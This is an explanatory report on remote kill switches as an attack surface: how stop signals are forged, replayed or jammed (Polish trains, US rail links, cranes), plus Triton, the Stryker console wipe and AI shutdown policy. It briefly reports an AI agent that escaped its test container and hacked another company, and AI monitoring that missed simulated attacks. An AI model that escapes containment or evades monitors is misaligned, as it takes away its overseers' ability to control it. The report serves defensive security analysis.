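# Kill Switches as Attack Surface and Instruments of Misuse

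## What a remote stop is and the two ways it can fail

A remote stop, commonly called a kill switch, halts or disables a machine, a service or an AI system from a distance. Some remote stops work by command, where someone sends an instruction to halt, and others by withdrawal, where someone takes away a thing the system needs, such as power, a network connection or a valid account. The aim is usually safety or security. But a person who can send the stop, forge it, or trick its rightful holder into using it can do harm with it, so every remote stop adds to the system's attack surface. CISA's *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an attack surface as the set of ways an adversary could get into a system and perhaps damage it.

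### Three everyday stops

The emergency-stop button on a factory machine often works over a few metres of wire, so it barely counts as remote, but the rules for it are unusually explicit. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for these buttons, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing, without interfering with other protections such as freeing a trapped worker. It must hold until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. Each button has a "span of control", the section of machinery it halts, and a shroud can make accidental presses less likely. The standard also requires designers to build the stop so that a person can press it without first weighing the consequences, which means the engineers have to weigh them in advance.

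A lost phone is a more obviously remote case. According to Apple's *Erase a device in Find Devices on iCloud.com*, the owner signs in to an Apple Account on the web and sends the missing device a command to erase itself. If the phone is online, the erase begins immediately. If not, it begins the next time the phone connects, and until then the owner can cancel it with the account password. Activation Lock then keeps the phone unusable until someone enters the owner's account details. Apple lets people sign in to do this without the usual two-factor code, presumably because the code would often go to the missing phone. This helps an owner act quickly, but it also makes the stop easier to abuse for anyone who has stolen the password.

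A commercial AI model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's servers, so the provider can stop serving it without reaching the customer's machine. Providers do this routinely. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a schedule for withdrawing old models, gives each one a retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Some cloud companies that offer the same models set their own dates, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another.

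All three stops have the same six parts, in the same order.

| Part | Factory button | Lost phone | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (the reason to stop) | A sleeve caught in a roller | The phone is missing | A retirement date, or a newly discovered danger |
| Decider (a person or a program) | Anyone within reach | Whoever signs in to the account | The provider |
| Command channel | A wire | The internet | The provider's internal systems |
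| Receiver | The machine's control circuit | The phone's software | The servers that handle requests |
| Stopped state | Machine at rest | Phone erased and locked | Requests fail |
| Restart | Manual reset, then a separate start | The owner's account and password | The provider restores access |

In a factory, one person sees the hazard, decides to stop the machine and presses the button. As the distance to the machine grows, these steps become separated. The person deciding relies on reports from people or sensors, the command crosses networks that person may not control, and the stopped system may be somewhere nobody can check on it.

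### Missed stops and wrongful stops

A missed stop is one that should have happened but did not, or that came too late. A wrongful stop is one that should not have happened, whether the cause was forgery, error, malice or coercion. Safety engineers have long used a similar distinction. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sort a safety system's failures into two main types: failing to act when there is a demand and acting when there is none.

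Making one failure rarer usually makes the other more likely. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline with two safety valves in series, both normally open. Closing either valve stops the flow. The second valve makes a missed stop much rarer, because it can still close in an emergency if the first one sticks. But it also makes a wrongful stop more likely, because it too can close by accident.

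The same pattern appears in the numbers when several sensors monitor for one danger. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a paper from an engineering consultancy, calculates rates for four arrangements. The table converts these rates into years, assuming they are hourly.

| Sensors that must signal danger | Chance of a missed stop in a real emergency | Average time between wrongful stops |
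|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3.3% | about 25 years |
| 1 of 2 | 0.14% | about 13 years |
| 2 of 2 | 6.6% | about 39,000 years |
| 2 of 3 | 0.43% | about 13,000 years |

Compared with a single sensor, two sensors that can each stop the plant make missed stops more than twenty times rarer but wrongful stops twice as common. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates wrongful stops but doubles the chance of a missed stop. Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule that if *k* out of *n* sensors must signal danger, the system can tolerate *n* − *k* sensors that fail to respond and *k* − 1 that raise a false alarm. These tolerances add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, increasing one reduces the other. Requiring two of three sensors to agree makes both failures rarer than with a single sensor, but only because it adds hardware, and each failure is still three times as likely as in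 the two-sensor arrangement that better prevents it.

The 39,000 years is an idealized figure. Kenexis' figures fit a calculation in which the sensors fail independently, but real sensors share wiring, weather and maintenance crews. Ye's formula for the two-must-agree case accounts for such shared causes. It gives the rate of wrongful stops as 2(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ, where λ is the rate of false signals from one sensor, T is the repair time and β is the share of false signals with a common cause. With β at zero and a repair time of 72 hours, the formula reproduces Kenexis' number, about 1,500 times better than a single sensor. With β at 5%, the advantage falls to about 20 times. An attacker who can feed both sensors the same false reading has in effect set β to 1, so the second sensor gives no protection against a wrongful stop, and the attacker can choose when that stop happens.

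A spurious stop can do harm, although industrial standards classify it as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the plant in a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand point to lost production, strain on equipment and the added danger of restarting, and to cases where the false activation is itself the hazard, such as an airbag that goes off while someone is driving. Ye adds that operators who see too many false stops lose trust in the safety function and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Making a system ever quicker to stop can therefore eventually make it more likely to miss a stop that is needed.

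People deciding whether to stop a system face the same trade-off with fewer numbers to guide them, and they can miss a needed stop even when all the equipment works. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, reports a warning from Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, that people may have to decide on an AI shutdown before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build, because they would lose money and fall behind competitors.

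Making stopping the default can counter that reluctance. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes such a rule at OpenAI. After an automated alert about an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own), staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This leads to some wrongful pauses but fewer missed ones. The rule only helps if the alarm goes off, however. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and that the monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time.

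### Who can cause a wrongful stop

It helps to separate stop authority, the recognised right to order a stop, from the technical ability to cause one. The two often sit with different people, and six kinds of actor can bring about a stop that should not have happened:

- An **outsider** has no right to the control and gets at it by forging a command, stealing a password or interfering with a signal.
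- An **insider**, such as an employee or administrator, holds the control for legitimate work and uses it out of a grudge, for gain or by mistake.
- The **supplier** made the system or runs it, and kept a way to reach it after the sale.
- A **state** can order a supplier to act, or break in itself. It may have legal authority over a system that it has no technical means of stopping.
- Someone who files a **false report** never touches the control. They supply a reason to stop, and an honest decider does the rest.
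- An **automated detector** has no motive at all and can simply be wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples are a fire detector that takes reflected sunlight for a fire, and one that responds to the real but harmless flame of a welder.

The standard defence against outsiders is authentication, which checks that a command came from someone entitled to send it and that nobody altered it on the way. It does little about the other five. A command from an insider, or from a manager who has believed a false report, is genuine and passes authentication, which does not check whether there was a good reason for the stop.

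An attacker can also trigger a remote stop with a replay attack, by capturing a valid command and sending it again later. The *replay attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes the capture of authentication information and its retransmission to produce an unauthorised effect. The attacker doesn't need to understand the message or break any code. If the receiver can't tell an old command from a new one, it will accept a copy of a legitimate stop command days later.

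In jamming, a cruder attack, the attacker "attempts to interfere with the reception of broadcast communications" (NIST, *jamming*) by drowning out or blocking the channel. The effect depends on how the stop works. If a machine halts only on command, jamming keeps it running and causes a missed stop. Nitzberg suggested the reverse design to Hall, a chip in a data centre that runs only as long as an approved message arrives every minute. Jamming would cut off that message and shut the chip down, causing a wrongful stop.

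Nitzberg's chip uses fail-safe design, in which a system goes to a state its designers presume to be safe, usually a halt, when a part or signal fails. Electropedia, the international electrical engineering vocabulary, notes in its *fail-safe* entry (2015) that the safe conditions "should be defined for the particular application", because stopping is not safe everywhere. Under NIST's *fail safe* entry, the failure might still compromise security. Anyone who can cause a failure that leads to a halt can also use it to stop the system.

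### How much an AI stop takes down

A factory stop button has a fixed span, a marked-off section of machinery, but the span of an AI stop varies widely. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published in November 2026 by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes narrow and broad interventions that are possible at several levels, from software and communications down to hardware and buildings. On a network, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. Physical interventions can target anything from a single chip to an entire data centre. Limits on access can be narrower still. Axios describes a commercial product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. Withdrawing a model falls in between, since it affects everyone who uses that model but leaves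 the provider's other models running.

Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader stop may do more collateral damage. Suspending an account mostly hurts its holder, while shutting down a data centre hurts every customer whose work was running there, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the incident. But a narrow stop works only if the responders know where the trouble is. When a malicious customer misuses a commercial model, blocking an address or restricting access may be enough. When an agent has escaped its test environment without the operator noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that responders may need to combine several broader stops, which takes more coordination. The choice of breadth is therefore another trade-off between the two failures, because a broader stop is less likely to miss its target but more likely to harm bystanders.

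Feldgoise and colleagues call the party that controls a stop mechanism the "intervention owner" and note that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Whoever orders a stop has to work out where the incident started, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible.

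Events in the summer of 2026 made these questions urgent by raising worries about both failures. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that in June the company disabled two models for all its customers after a government directive that it considered a misunderstanding. Then OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped its container during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, Axios reports. By early September, OpenAI was telling members of Congress that its engineers were working on automated shutdown, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). A bipartisan bill then pending would require large developers to have the means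 to shut their systems down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Later that month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems, after one of the company's researchers had resigned over the risk of human extinction and its chief executive had called for slower progress.

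## Forged, replayed and jammed stop signals

Many stop signals still in use on railways and building sites have no authentication at all, mostly because their designers feared that a genuine signal would fail to work. If a signaller sees a lorry stuck on a crossing, every train nearby has to brake, including trains that belong to other companies and carry other makers' radios. Each check a receiver makes before obeying adds a way for a genuine alarm to fail, for example because one radio has an outdated key. Deliberate false alarms seemed a smaller risk because few people outside the industry then had suitable transmitters. In *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) found similar priorities in the remote controls of cranes and other heavy machines. The safety features were there to prevent injuries from malfunctions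 and unexpected conditions, and any protection against attackers was a side effect.

### Radio-stop in Poland

Polish trains have an emergency function called radio-stop, which brakes a train to a halt when the locomotive's radio receives a fixed sequence of three tones. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier on Security, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying that anyone could send the tones with as little as $30 of radio equipment. He also said that Polish radio and railway forums had described the method for years. Because the tones never change, the receiver cannot distinguish a forged or replayed signal from a real one.

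In August 2023 people began to exploit this on a larger scale. At about 23:30 on Friday 25 August, false signals stopped more than 20 trains around Szczecin, in the north-west, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. On Sunday, false signals near Białystok, on the other side of the country, stopped four passenger trains and three freight trains. By Monday, the weekend's disruption had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The figure of about 20 trains that often appears in accounts of the case covers only the first night in one region. Another 25 trains stopped on Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

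Somebody had also broadcast the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over the railway radio, and a deputy interior minister called the stops an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The security news site Niebezpiecznik thought they were probably pranks, though a prank disrupts the railway as much as sabotage does. It objected to the word "cyberattack" because the sender doesn't have to break into anything. Police arrested two men in Białystok, aged 24 and 29, one of them a serving police officer, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

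False radio-stops were already routine by then. The following counts come from *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report on railway crisis management by Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK). The last column is the delay divided by the number of signals.

| Year | Unauthorised signals | Total train delay | Delay per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 488 | 495 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
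| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 2023, to 30 September | 561 | 1,494 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

These delays are surprisingly small. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the network operator PKP PLK, explained in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and the driver talk immediately after a stop, and that the trains move on within minutes if nobody in the area sent a real alarm. Because this check happens after the train brakes, it doesn't slow down a genuine stop. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the worst reports from Szczecin. Twenty trains standing for two and a half hours would add up to 3,000 minutes, twice the total for the first nine months of 2023. Either most of those trains left much earlier or the auditors counted delays more narrowly.

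According to the same report, a supplier's faulty software update in March 2022 knocked out signalling across much of the network and delayed trains by 128,579 minutes, about 30 times the total delay from the false signals in the table. An earlier audit by the same office, published in 2018, credited radio-stop with preventing 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017, against 1,873 unauthorised signals. That is about 32 false alarms per accident prevented, which most railways would accept when each causes a delay of a few minutes.

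This calculation only holds while the abuse stays amateurish and scattered. A more determined person can choose where the trains stop. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, from Poland's internal security agency (ABW), describes the arrest of a 57-year-old man in Wrocław. He had been stopping trains on the city's bridges since March 2024, and the agency believed he risked causing a major disaster. The agency needed months of work and help from several other services, including military counterintelligence and the telecoms regulator, to catch him in the act in April 2025.

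The remedy has been slow. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* reports that, after the rise in false signals, Merchel promised to speed up the change from analogue to digital radios, at a cost of about 200 million zlotys. In a January 2025 letter to parliament, the infrastructure ministry said that PKP PLK planned to start studying a modified signal that outsiders would find harder to imitate, and was already replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle it (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). GSM-R, a digital system that would let the railway encode the signal, covered about 1,600 km of line. A project to install it on about 13,800 km was held up in mediation with the contractor, and the ministry could not give a completion date.

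The letter also says that the operator can't switch off the analogue signal completely until the digital system is running. Until then the old tones have to keep working, because a train that didn't respond to them might fail to stop in a real emergency. The fear of a missed stop shaped the original design and also makes it hard to replace. An attacker can keep using the old signal for as long as any train still responds to it.

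### The American end-of-train link

Schneier on Security's *Hacking Trains* (2025) recounts how American freight railways began replacing the caboose, a crew wagon at the back of the train, with an end-of-train device in the 1980s. The device reports by radio to a unit in the locomotive and applies the brakes at the rear when it receives a command. CISA's July 2025 advisory, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, describes a flaw in this link, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727. An attacker with a software-defined radio, which uses a computer to generate its signals, could send their own brake commands. That could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

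The link checks its messages only for damage. It uses a BCH code, a type of checksum that works on the same principle as this much simpler one. Suppose each message is three digits long and the sender adds a fourth, the last digit of their sum. The digits of 472 add up to 13, so the sender transmits 4723. If noise turns the 2 into a 9, the first three digits add up to 20, so the last digit should be 0, and the receiver discards the message. But anyone who knows the rule can make up a new message, such as 915, add the correct final digit, and send 9155, which the receiver will accept. A checksum shows that a message arrived as it was sent, but not who sent it. Verifying the sender would require a calculation involving a secret, such as a digital signature, and catching replays would also require a freshness check.

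Neil Smith, one of two researchers whom CISA credits, found the flaw in 2012 while working with one of the agency's predecessors. Most of the history below comes from his account, as told in SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. The Association of American Railroads, the trade group that maintains the protocol, wanted him to prove the danger in the real world, which was hard to do without endangering a train. In 2016 the *Boston Review* published an article based on his findings, and the association disputed it within days. The second researcher, Eric Reuter, found the flaw independently and presented it at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2018. Smith reported it again in 2024 and later learned that somebody had told the association about it in 2005.

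Smith and CISA disagree about how serious the flaw is. Smith said that an attacker with less than $500 of hardware could control a train's brakes from far away, cause derailments or shut down the whole national railway. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, replied that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, and that widespread attacks would require a large presence across the country. The need for deep knowledge is a weak barrier, because a researcher has already presented the flaw at a hacker conference. Butera's point about scale is stronger, since each transmitter reaches only the trains within its range. The Polish case suggests that a few people with radios can disrupt several regions at once, but also that the trains soon move again. However, the Polish signal only stops trains, and a forged command that damages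 the brakes would be much more serious. When CISA last updated its advisory, in September 2025, it knew of no public case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

No quick fix is available. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says the weakness lies in the shared standard and there is currently no plan for a software fix for existing devices. The firewalls and private networks that CISA recommends protect computer networks but would not block signals from a transmitter beside the track. In spring 2025 the Association of American Railroads chose a new radio standard, IEEE 802.16t. According to the vendor's announcement, *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol Pioneered by Ondas Networks* (GuruFocus, 2025), upgrades were to start in 2026. About 45,000 end-of-train devices and 25,000 locomotive units need upgrading.

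Smith was less hopeful. Cybersecurity Dive reports his view that the new systems would not be ready before 2027, and CyberInsider gives his estimate of five to seven years and $7–10 billion for the full replacement. That is $100,000 or more per device, so the estimate is either too high or covers much more than the devices. The association's statement, printed in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, describes the benefits of next-generation equipment and doesn't directly address the flaw. On either schedule, the old link will have stayed in service for more than twenty years after the first report.

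### Cranes and other industrial machines

Radio has also replaced the wire between many emergency-stop buttons and the machines they control. Andersson and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro found an overhead crane that a factory had installed with a wired controller in 1997, switched to radio in 2012 and left untouched since. An attacker now only needs to be within radio range, rather than having to reach the crane or its cable.

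The team studied the technical documents of 17 vendors and examined products from seven of them. They also drove around an area of 10 km radius, found more than a dozen construction sites that used such remotes, and got permission to run tests at eight. They sorted the attacks into five classes:

- **Replay**, in which the attacker records a command and sends it again.
- **Command injection**, in which the attacker constructs new commands.
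- **Emergency-stop abuse**, in which the attacker keeps sending the stop command.
- **Malicious re-pairing**, in which the attacker gets the machine to accept a different transmitter.
- **Malicious reprogramming**, in which the attacker alters the software of the remote control itself.

Most of these machines use a pairing code, which resembles authentication. Each receiver responds only to the transmitter with the matching code, so two cranes of the same model can work side by side. But the code is fixed, and anyone who learns it can impersonate the transmitter completely. According to Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers*, none of the products the team inspected used rolling codes, which change with every message.

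Andersson and colleagues found no evidence that the start and emergency-stop commands had any special encoding in the devices they analysed, though they had expected some because so much depends on these commands. An emergency stop overrides every other command and holds until a manual reset. The team demonstrated that they could keep machines out of action for as long as they kept sending this one command. Trend Micro also built a pocket-sized radio that an attacker could leave on a site and operate from elsewhere.

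These findings date from 2019, and some vendors had already issued updates by then. Installing an update usually meant reaching the receiver on top of the machine, opening its case and connecting a cable. Operators tend to leave such equipment alone until it breaks, so many older units may never have been updated.

### Jamming a machine that fails safe

Even if all these systems had perfect authentication, an attacker could still jam the channel. Jamming would keep a machine that halts on command running, but it would stop one that halts on silence, like the chip that Nitzberg proposed. Where authentication fails, an attacker could forge a stop command to halt the first kind of machine, or a signal to continue that keeps the second running.

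| Attack | Machine halts on command | Machine halts on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a message | Wrongful stop, from a false "stop" | Missed stop, from a false "keep running" |
| Jamming the channel | Missed stop | Wrongful stop |

Authentication addresses only the first row. It lets the receiver reject false messages, but a jammer can still block genuine ones and so halt a fail-safe machine without knowing any keys.

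Designers can make the machine wait before it reacts to missing messages, which works well against ordinary interference. Suppose a controller sends an authenticated "keep running" message every second, and random noise destroys 1% of them. A machine that halts at the first missing message would stop wrongly about every 100 seconds. If it halts only after *n* messages in a row have gone missing, the average time between wrongful stops is about 100ⁿ seconds, or 12 days for *n* = 3 and more than 300 years for *n* = 5. A genuine stop then takes a few seconds longer. But, as with the paired sensors, the calculation assumes independent failures, and a jammer destroys all the messages together. Five seconds of jamming would stop the *n* = 5 machine. A longer wait forces the attacker to jam for longer, but it also gives a runaway machine more time to do damage.

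Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reports that a failure of the German railway's digital radio system halted trains nationwide for about two hours on the evening of 23 June 2026. Nobody had sent a false command, and there was no report of an attack. Poland plans to use digital radio to prevent forged stop signals. This may well work, but if trains cannot run without the radio network, attackers could stop them by disabling it.

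Trend Micro recommends "virtual fencing" to crane users, which involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. The remote control and the machine must also be in contact over a second, short-range channel such as infrared. This makes it harder to forge commands from a distance, but it also disables the machine whenever the second channel fails, so someone who wants to stop work on the site can disrupt either signal.

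### Triton and the controllers behind the stop

In 2017 intruders used the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, rather than a radio signal, to reach its safety controllers, the separate computers that shut the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. They installed software, now called Triton, that could reprogram those controllers. The security company FireEye investigated and published its analysis that December.

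The intruders exposed themselves by causing a shutdown. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, run the same program on redundant processors and compare them. When the intruders' changes made the copies differ, the controllers went to their fail-safe state and shut the process down. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack, and their indictment describes two such emergency shutdowns. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the shutdown it investigated was an accident. The intruders could probably have stopped production through the plant's ordinary control system, which they already had access to. FireEye thought that their going on to the safety controllers suggested they were working towards physical damage.

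An attacker who controls a safety controller can order a shutdown when nothing is wrong, or change the program so that the plant keeps running through an emergency. They can also create that emergency by attacking the ordinary controls. Authentication between the sensors and the controller would not have prevented this, because the target was the program that interprets the readings. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but the plant's staff had left it in the position that allows reprogramming.

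## Management consoles that can disable every device at once

A management console is software that lets an administrator command many devices at once. Companies use consoles to install software, enforce password rules and erase lost laptops. Each device must first enrol, storing the credentials it needs to recognise the console and giving the console powers that the device's own user may not have. It then checks in over the internet, collects any waiting commands and carries them out. An intruder who gets into the console can therefore command the devices without forging a radio signal or reprogramming a controller.

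Authentication doesn't establish whether a wipe is justified, and asking the user to confirm it would defeat the purpose, since the person holding a stolen laptop may be the thief. A laptop therefore receives the same command whether it is the only one being erased or every laptop in the company is. Anyone who logs in to a sufficiently powerful administrator account can do either.

### The attack on Stryker

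Stryker, a medical technology company with about 56,000 employees, managed their devices with Microsoft Intune, a cloud-based management console. An attacker took over one administrator account and used it to create another with the role of Global Administrator, which has the widest powers in a company's Microsoft environment. Between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC on 11 March 2026, the attacker sent Intune's ordinary wipe command to nearly 80,000 devices. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) relays this account from an unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer.

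A separate anonymous source also told Krebs on Security (2026) about a mass wipe through Intune. The wipe also affected some employees' personal phones, apparently because using Outlook on them had allowed the company's console to erase them. Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest hub outside the United States.

A group called Handala claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Handala presents itself as an activist group, but the security company Palo Alto Networks links it to Iran's intelligence ministry. The group had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and its figure works out to more than three and a half devices per employee. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. That is consistent with a total of 80,000 devices if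 the rest were mostly phones and tablets.

Early accounts also wrongly described the attack as free of malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported in its 23 March entry that investigators had found a malicious file, which the attacker used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other machines. The reported wipe still required only a command that Intune offers to every customer.

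Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks. The company told regulators on 9 April that its factories and ordering systems were fully working again, according to Whooley's *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026). Sales grew 2.6% in the first quarter, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of the previous year, though executives expected to make up the lost business later.

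Stryker's medical products kept working throughout because they did not depend on its internal Microsoft environment. But hospitals also relied on Stryker staff whose office devices the attacker had erased, and some operations were delayed. Becker's *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases* cites a Bloomberg report about a man in Boston whose hip operation was postponed after staff had prepared him for surgery, because a Stryker representative could not deliver a bone-graft kit. A child who needed a custom skull implant had her operation moved to April because the implant was stuck abroad.

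### What CISA recommended

A week after the attack, CISA urged American organisations to tighten control of their consoles. Its advice has three main parts:

- **Narrower roles.** Each administrator should have only the permissions needed for daily work, over only the relevant users and devices. A stolen account that can wipe phones in one office is much less useful than one that can wipe everything.
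- **Stronger logins.** Administrators should use a form of multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, so that tricking someone into revealing a password and a one-time code is not enough.
- **A second approval.** Sensitive actions, such as wiping devices or changing administrators' permissions, should wait until a second administrator account approves them.

The law firm Alston & Bird also points to just-in-time access, which CISA's alert links to. With just-in-time access, administrators receive their strongest powers only when they need them, so an account stolen at a random moment will probably be much less powerful.

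The second approval seems the most direct safeguard against what happened at Stryker, but an intruder who can create administrator accounts can use a new one to give that approval. The Stryker attacker reportedly created such an account. Requiring approval for changes to permissions helps, provided the requirement also covers the system where administrators create accounts.

### Viasat's modems and CrowdStrike's update

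Attackers had previously used a fleet's own management commands to disable it. Viasat, an American satellite company, sells broadband in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the part of the ground network from which operators manage customers' modems. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Starting at about 04:15 UTC on 24 February, modems across much of Europe went offline over roughly 45 minutes.

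Viasat initially put the number in the tens of thousands. In 2023 its security chief, Mark Colaluca, put it at 40,000 to 45,000, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. US and EU officials believed the attackers wanted to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications, but the attack also affected 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Colaluca said Viasat hadn't known a large wind farm depended on its service.

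The two accounts differ on the attackers' method. In March 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that they had used its normal process for updating modem software. Colaluca later said they had reached the server that delivers updates and used it to send destructive software. In both accounts, the modems accepted the instructions because the instructions came from a part of the network that the modems were set up to trust.

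A factory reset could fully restore a modem, but many of the disabled ones could not get the repair over the air. Replacing them was quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March. Meanwhile the attackers used other modems to flood the network with traffic, which made it harder for customers to reconnect.

The much larger CrowdStrike outage of 2024 involved no attacker. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on its customers' computers, and it regularly sends them new rules for detecting attacks. These updates aren't meant to stop anything from running, but on 19 July 2024 a faulty rules file crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

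CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mismatch. One type of rule was defined with 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software never had to look there. When one of the new rules required a comparison with the 21st value, the software read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. The automated checker had approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

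CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. The withdrawal didn't fix machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers restore their systems.

| | Viasat, 2022 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Stryker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Intruder in the management network | Faulty update | Stolen administrator account |
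| Devices disabled | 40,000–45,000 | About 8.5 million | Nearly 80,000 |
| Main period of damage | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes | 3 hours |
| Recovery | Nearly 30,000 replacement modems shipped within five weeks | About 99% of Windows machines back online within ten days | Operations restored after three to four weeks |

CrowdStrike's mistake disabled about a hundred times as many devices as the attack on Stryker, simply because the company's channel reached more of them. Intent mattered more to the recovery, because CrowdStrike was trying to undo the damage within about an hour, while Viasat's attackers kept working to prevent repairs.

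### The off switch in the electricity meter

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, security researchers at Cambridge, had warned about this concentration of power years earlier, when energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters, many with a switch that could cut off a home remotely. Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who Controls the off Switch?*, say the switch's main purpose was to move customers who didn't pay their bills to a prepayment tariff. It could also support cheaper tariffs for customers who agreed to occasional interruptions, and rolling power cuts during shortages. The Register (2010) reported that utilities liked the meters because they made it easier to take readings and control supply when demand was high.

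Anderson and Fuloria argue that a hostile government or terrorist group that wants to cripple a country would do best to cut off its electricity, because almost everything else soon stops as well. Previously, that required attacking power stations and transmission lines, which operators were defending increasingly well. Remote switches in electricity meters gave attackers a way to bypass those defences. The vulnerability came from combining the commands that disconnect a home, the software and updates that run in the meter, and the cryptographic keys that authenticate both. Someone who stole the keys could send commands that every meter would accept as genuine.

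"Who Controls the Off Switch?" calls the loss of a country's electricity the cyber equivalent of a nuclear strike. That seems too strong for an attack that only sends "off" commands to smart meters, since the utility could send "on" commands once it regained control. The comparison is more plausible if the attackers also replace the meters' keys or software. The utility might then have to send an engineer to every home, much as Viasat had to ship new modems, but to vastly more customers and during a power cut.

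Remedies should preserve the utility's ability to reconnect customers as well as prevent malicious disconnections. Utilities could keep the keys for software updates separate from the keys for switching, so that an attacker who steals the switching keys can't use them to lock the utility out. A manual override at the meter would also help, though customers who haven't paid could use it too. A limit on the rate of disconnections suits the switch's main purpose unusually well, because utilities deal with unpaid bills one household at a time. Rolling power cuts do require many disconnections at once, but grid operators can switch off whole districts, as they did before smart meters.

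### Capping the number of commands

The same kind of limit can apply to a company's laptops. Suppose the console accepts at most *c* wipe commands an hour and the company takes *d* hours to notice and stop an attack. The attacker can then wipe at most *c* × *d* devices. But if the company needs to wipe all *N* of its devices, that will take *N* / *c* hours. The table applies these formulas to a fleet of 80,000 devices. Its case without a cap uses the pace of the Stryker attack, about 27,000 devices an hour.

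| Cap on wipes per hour | Devices lost if detection takes 30 minutes | Devices lost if detection takes 3 hours | Time for a legitimate wipe of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | about 13,300 | 80,000 | 3 hours |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 16 hours |
| 500 | 250 | 1,500 | nearly 7 days |
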